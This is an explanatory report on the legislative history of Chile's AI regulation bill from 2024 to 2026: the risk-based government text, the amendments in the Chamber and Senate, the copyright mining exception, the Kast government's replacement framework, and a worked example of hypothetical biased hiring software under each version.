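Outside security and defence, the bill treated the state much like a company, so a public hospital using AI to manage its waiting list could have had duties under the law. But fining the hospital would take money from patients' care, and patients cannot easily switch to another waiting list. The register and prior audits that the UC scholars proposed would protect patients better than a fine afterwards.

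### Duties for companies, rights for people

Smart, a research fellow at Anglia Ruskin University in Britain, compared the original versions of AI bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru. Smart judges the Chilean government's bill fairly favorably, describing it as rights-oriented and attentive to the environment. According to the paper, it was the only one of Chile's eight AI proposals with enforceable duties on explanation, transparency and the ability to contest a decision. Most of the others dealt with narrower subjects, and several simply added AI to the criminal code.

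Critics say the bill wrote these protections as technical conditions and created no new rights. Article 8 required operators to build systems that people could understand and supervise, but it did not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation of the system's decision. Brazil's main AI bill originally included rights to know when AI is in use, to receive an explanation and to contest the outcome, although the Senate later weakened them.

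The difference matters when the regulator is small, because people can use a right without waiting for an inspector. Chile's data protection law already contains part of what is missing. It gives people the right to object to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them and to ask for human review, but it will now apply only from October 2027.

Smart also finds that Chile's proposals give the public little role in governing AI. Civil society would have had only two of the advisory council's sixteen seats. According to its slides for CCS, the ministry led three working groups, including one for industry but none for civil society. The committee on science and the future did, however, hold public hearings.

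These critics agree with business groups on several points. Smart also sees that Chile relies on foreign models and has limited institutional capacity, but treats this as a reason to build stronger institutions, whereas business groups wanted lighter rules. Magliona Markovicth, who wanted the law to protect rights, shared the companies' concerns that the risk classification was complicated, the rules could become rigid, and the treatment of generative AI was unclear. The vague definition of high risk that troubled companies would also have left people harmed by their software unable to tell whether the companies had broken the law.

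## What Congress and the next government changed

The Boric government sent the deputies seven sets of amendments to its own bill. According to the Science Ministry's handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno*, three came during the first round in the committee on science and the future and four during the second. Deputies proposed many more amendments, and the committee dealt with over 100 in the second round alone. When the bill left the Chamber in October 2025, it had 18 permanent articles, down from 31.

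### A bill without a budget

After the committee's first round, the bill went to the Finance Committee, which could vote only on the one article that cost money. The president's message, sent by the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, had proposed a small technology and AI department in the Science Ministry to support the advisory council. The government had budgeted only for the salary of a department head in that ministry. Committee members doubted that the estimate was complete, objected to the new post and recommended rejecting the article.

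Their doubt resembled the complaint that Chile lacked the means to enforce the law. The government responded by deleting the article in the second round. MinCiencia cites austerity and a wish to keep the debate on the bill's substance. The deletion settled the dispute over the post but did not improve enforcement, because the Data Protection Agency would have investigated breaches and the article had never funded inspectors.

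### The votes in the Chamber

The full Chamber approved the bill in general on 4 August 2025, by 63 votes to 47 with 6 abstentions. (The main text of the handover report dates the vote to May, but a footnote gives the exact sitting.) Etcheverry had left the ministry twelve days earlier, so her successor, Aldo Valle, was minister at the time of the vote.

The committee had been unanimous, but 47 deputies voted against the bill as a whole. MinCiencia nonetheless describes the Finance Committee's objections as mainly about money and misunderstandings. The deputies voted a few weeks after the technology sector made its objections public, though the timing alone does not show that companies changed anyone's mind.

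According to MinCiencia, the government's second-round amendments were meant to make the drafting more precise, increase support for innovation and give the public more transparency. The first two aims correspond to what companies had asked for. The ministry also writes that it adjusted the bill after hearing industry's fear of excessive burdens and civil society's concern about ethical gaps. It does not say which amendments responded to which complaints, so the record supports only a general link between the criticism and the changes.

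Companies' main argument against the government's bill was much the same as one the ministry had used against the deputies' 2023 motion. MinCiencia recalls warnings that a detailed, rigid scheme designed for other countries would be expensive for Chilean start-ups, and it presents the government's bill as the balanced alternative.

The committee finished its second round on 6 October 2025. When the full Chamber voted on the details later that month, members asked for separate votes on several provisions, and the Chamber rejected some of them. MinCiencia writes that the bill could not go to the Senate complete, and it advises the next government to start from the committee's version rather than the Chamber's. The ministry evidently considered some of the rejected provisions important.

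### The text that reached the Senate

The shorter text kept the European structure. It retained the four risk levels, the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation, and the maximum fine of 20,000 UTM. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026) reports that the Senate still names the EU AI Act as the bill's inspiration. The deputies had therefore made the bill lighter without answering the critics who rejected the European model.

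The Senate's explanation suggests changes on other points. It mentions strict limits and greater duties for AI used in education, employment, health and public order. The May 2024 bill named no such fields and left the whole high-risk list to a later regulation, and the resulting uncertainty was the companies' most persuasive complaint. If the fields were named, a maker of hiring software would know that the stricter rules applied to it, although a company selling to hospitals would still need to know which of its products were covered.

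The explanation also refers to a body that would supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. The original bill let the Data Protection Agency demand information but gave it no express power to audit. An audit power would partly address the criticism that enforcement was weak, provided the audits were funded.

The Senate describes the exceptions to the ban on live biometric identification as "very qualified", but the 2024 wording let police use the technology against crime in general. Either the deputies narrowed the exception or the Senate understates how broad it is.

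MinCiencia also lists a duty to identify AI-generated content. The original bill required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, which would cover a chatbot but not a synthetic photograph sent by a person. The added duty fits the government's third aim, transparency. The ministry bases its recommendations on the committee's version, so the duty may not have survived the separate votes.

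### The copyright exception

The text and data mining exception in article 31 brought artists into a debate that had mostly involved companies and lawyers. The Unión Nacional de Artistas, an umbrella body founded in 2012 for guilds, unions and royalty-collection societies, was among those that took part. In *Proyecto de Ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*, its executive director, Torres (2024), described the union to legislators as a defender of authors' rights and artistic work.

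The exception mattered to such groups because it would have removed the need for a licence. For example, a developer training a music generator on 10,000 Chilean songs could have copied them for statistical analysis without paying, instead of possibly having to negotiate with the owners or their collecting society.

The only safeguard was that the analysis must not be a disguised way of exploiting the works. A musician could argue that a generator that produces competing songs does just that. The developer could reply that it had only measured patterns and that no listener would hear the copies. The president's message did not settle this, so the courts would have had to decide.

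The EU's 2019 copyright directive also allows text and data mining, but owners can reserve their rights and so keep their works out of commercial training. Owners cannot refuse research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. The message describes no right of refusal for owners in Chile. On both copyright and police cameras, the bill protected people less than the European rules that critics said it copied.

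There was a serious argument for free use. A Chilean start-up cannot easily negotiate with thousands of copyright owners, whereas a large foreign company can pay for licences or train its models in a country with looser rules. A strict Chilean law might therefore bring musicians little money and still leave local developers at a disadvantage. But this argument supports cheap collective licences as much as free use.

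The issue resurfaced in 2026 in the new government's economic reform. In July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a "third version" of the reform's article on AI and intellectual property, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). The promise suggests that the first two versions had not settled the matter. Members of the Senate's Finance Committee seriously doubted whether the article belonged in the reform.

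The 2024 bill would have given developers free use of published works in the same law that gave them duties towards the public. Moving the exception to an economic reform meant they could gain that use without the duties. In December the question was open again in the AI bill, and Olmos and Rivera list the use of protected works among the matters left for debate.

### Lincolao's case for a different law

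MinCiencia had asked its successors to finish the bill and keep its safeguards whichever government was in office. President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, chose to replace the text. At the end of August, T13 reported that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, objected to a model centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. Her alternative drew on the United States and Singapore and aimed to attract investment and encourage innovation.

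She explained her reasons in an October interview with Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, after accompanying Kast on a tour of the United States. She wanted a flexible framework law and called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. She said the public conversation could not be one of fear, "because fear paralyses". She accepted that AI would increase unemployment but hoped training would help.

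Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) adds that the new text would have no risk categories. Lincolao warned that a country that only observes is a passenger, and he wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation "at all levels".

Etcheverry could have said much of this, as she had also wanted to replace fear with knowledge and had argued that protection helps AI to spread. But her ministry thought the absence of clear rules held companies back, while Lincolao blamed rules that start from possible harm. Neither has offered evidence from Chilean companies that would settle the disagreement.

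Lincolao's plan partly resembles the proposal by Amunátegui and other Universidad Católica scholars to drop the risk categories and rely on sector rules. However, Lincolao proposed a framework law for AI, which the scholars thought made no sense. They also wanted Chile's rules to work alongside those of other countries, and dropping the risk categories could make that harder within Latin America.

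Some early reactions concerned the possible downsides of the change. Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, reported experts' warning that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Gandolfi (2026), in the newspaper column *Ley de IA en Chile*, objected to treating the debate as a contest between people who want to speed the technology up and people who want to restrict it. For Gandolfi, the useful question was which form of governance would protect people and let Chile develop its own AI capabilities.

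### The quarrel over a tax break

Lincolao also met resistance within the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported technical, legal and fiscal objections to her draft from the ministry that manages the president's legislative agenda, Kast's team of advisers and the Finance Ministry. The fiscal objection concerned 100 per cent accelerated depreciation for technology companies.

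Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company uses it. Suppose a company buys servers for 100 million pesos and expects them to last five years. Normally it would deduct 20 million from its taxable profit each year. With accelerated depreciation of 100 per cent, it could deduct the whole 100 million at once. At an illustrative tax rate of 25 per cent, the company would pay 20 million pesos less in the first year and 5 million more in each of the next four. The state would eventually collect the same amount, but later, and the shortfall would persist as long as companies kept buying equipment.

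The measure would have answered critics who said Etcheverry's bill offered no economic incentives. It would have helped companies that own data centres far more than small software firms that rent their computing power. Quiroz's team rejected it, according to T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026). Olmos and Rivera now list tax incentives among the subjects still to be debated. Senators cannot revive the idea by themselves, because Chile's constitution allows only the president to propose tax measures.

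### A vote before the new text

Because of the delay, the Senate's committee on future challenges and science voted in early November 2026 without the amendment it had been waiting for. Its five members, chaired by Rojo Edwards, unanimously approved the bill in general, making it ready for the full Senate, CNN Chile reported. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

As in the Chamber, the unanimous vote was little indication of what the senators thought of the bill's content, and this time they knew that the government meant to replace the text.

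The government filed its replacement amendment on the day of the deadline. Olmos and Rivera describe an enabling framework law that would let anyone develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It would focus heavily on the state and leave penalties to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

The promise of no prior authorisation changes little, because Etcheverry's bill did not require it either. The larger change is to penalties after a product goes on sale. The 2024 bill set fines for breaching AI duties, while the new text relies on other laws to punish harm. This addresses the business objection to heavy penalties for vaguely defined breaches, and it moves the enforcement problem to whichever authority applies each of those laws.

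The focus on the state could address another criticism, that the original bill treated a public hospital much like a company. That will depend on what public bodies must do, such as register their systems or explain decisions to the people affected.

Etcheverry does not appear to have responded publicly in the first days after the filing, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by 7 December. If the senators adopt the replacement, the bill must go back to the Chamber. Chileans elected a new Chamber in November 2025, so the deputies voting on the changes would not be the same group that passed the risk-based version.

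### One hiring program under three texts

In a hypothetical case, a Santiago company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill warehouse jobs. The software learned from the chain's past hiring, which favoured men, and it now ranks equally qualified women lower.

| | Bill of May 2024 | Text sent to the Senate in 2025 | Replacement amendment of December 2026 |
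|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the software | High risk in the government's own example, but awaiting an official list | Employment named as a field with greater duties | No risk categories, as Lincolao announced in October |
| The maker | Must control risks, check training data, document the system and build in logs and human supervision | Has the greater duties that apply to AI in employment | Needs no prior authorisation and must obey general laws |
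| The employer | Must have the system supervised, monitor its results and switch it off if it breaks the rules | Also covered, as a user of the system | Must obey labour, discrimination and data laws |
| Who could punish a breach | Data Protection Agency, with fines of up to 10,000 UTM | A supervisory body, with fines of up to 20,000 UTM depending on gravity | The authorities and courts that apply those other laws |

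Under the 2024 bill, the maker should have noticed the problem before selling the software. Besides the technical duties in article 8, article 7 required high-risk systems to prevent the creation of stereotypes. Article 10 made the supermarket, as the deployer, responsible for monitoring the software once it was in use. If the results showed that women were at a disadvantage, article 9 required the supermarket to switch the software off, with the maker's help where appropriate.

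The bill also counted a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident, which anyone could report to the Agency. The people affected were to receive notice within 72 hours of the maker or employer learning of the incident. A woman rejected for a job might have learned this way that software had ranked her, although the bill set no fine for failing to tell her.

The 2025 text would have made it easier for both companies to see that the law applied to them. If the supervisory body could actually audit high-risk systems, it could have submitted pairs of applications that differed only in having a man's or a woman's name and compared the scores, which would be far better evidence than the maker's own records.

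Under the December 2026 text, the two companies could not be fined for breaking the AI law, but they could still break other laws. The Labour Code forbids discrimination in hiring. The anti-discrimination law, as Congress passed it in 2012, lets a victim go to court, but its fines are only 5 to 50 UTM. The top fine is about 3.6 million pesos, 1/200 of the maximum for high-risk systems in Etcheverry's bill.

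The data protection law has more force. As passed in 2024, it allows fines of up to 20,000 UTM, the same ceiling as the AI bill. It also gives job applicants a right to object to fully automated decisions, but this right is less useful if a recruiter formally makes the choice after reading the software's ranking, because the employer can argue that the software did not decide alone.

General laws also leave out the harm caused by inaccurate software. Suppose the software treats men and women alike and handles their data lawfully, but rejects good candidates because of the layout of their CVs. The 2024 bill required adequate accuracy, so the Agency could have fined the maker. Under the new text, the supermarket could complain about a poor product, but the rejected candidates would have much less law to rely on.
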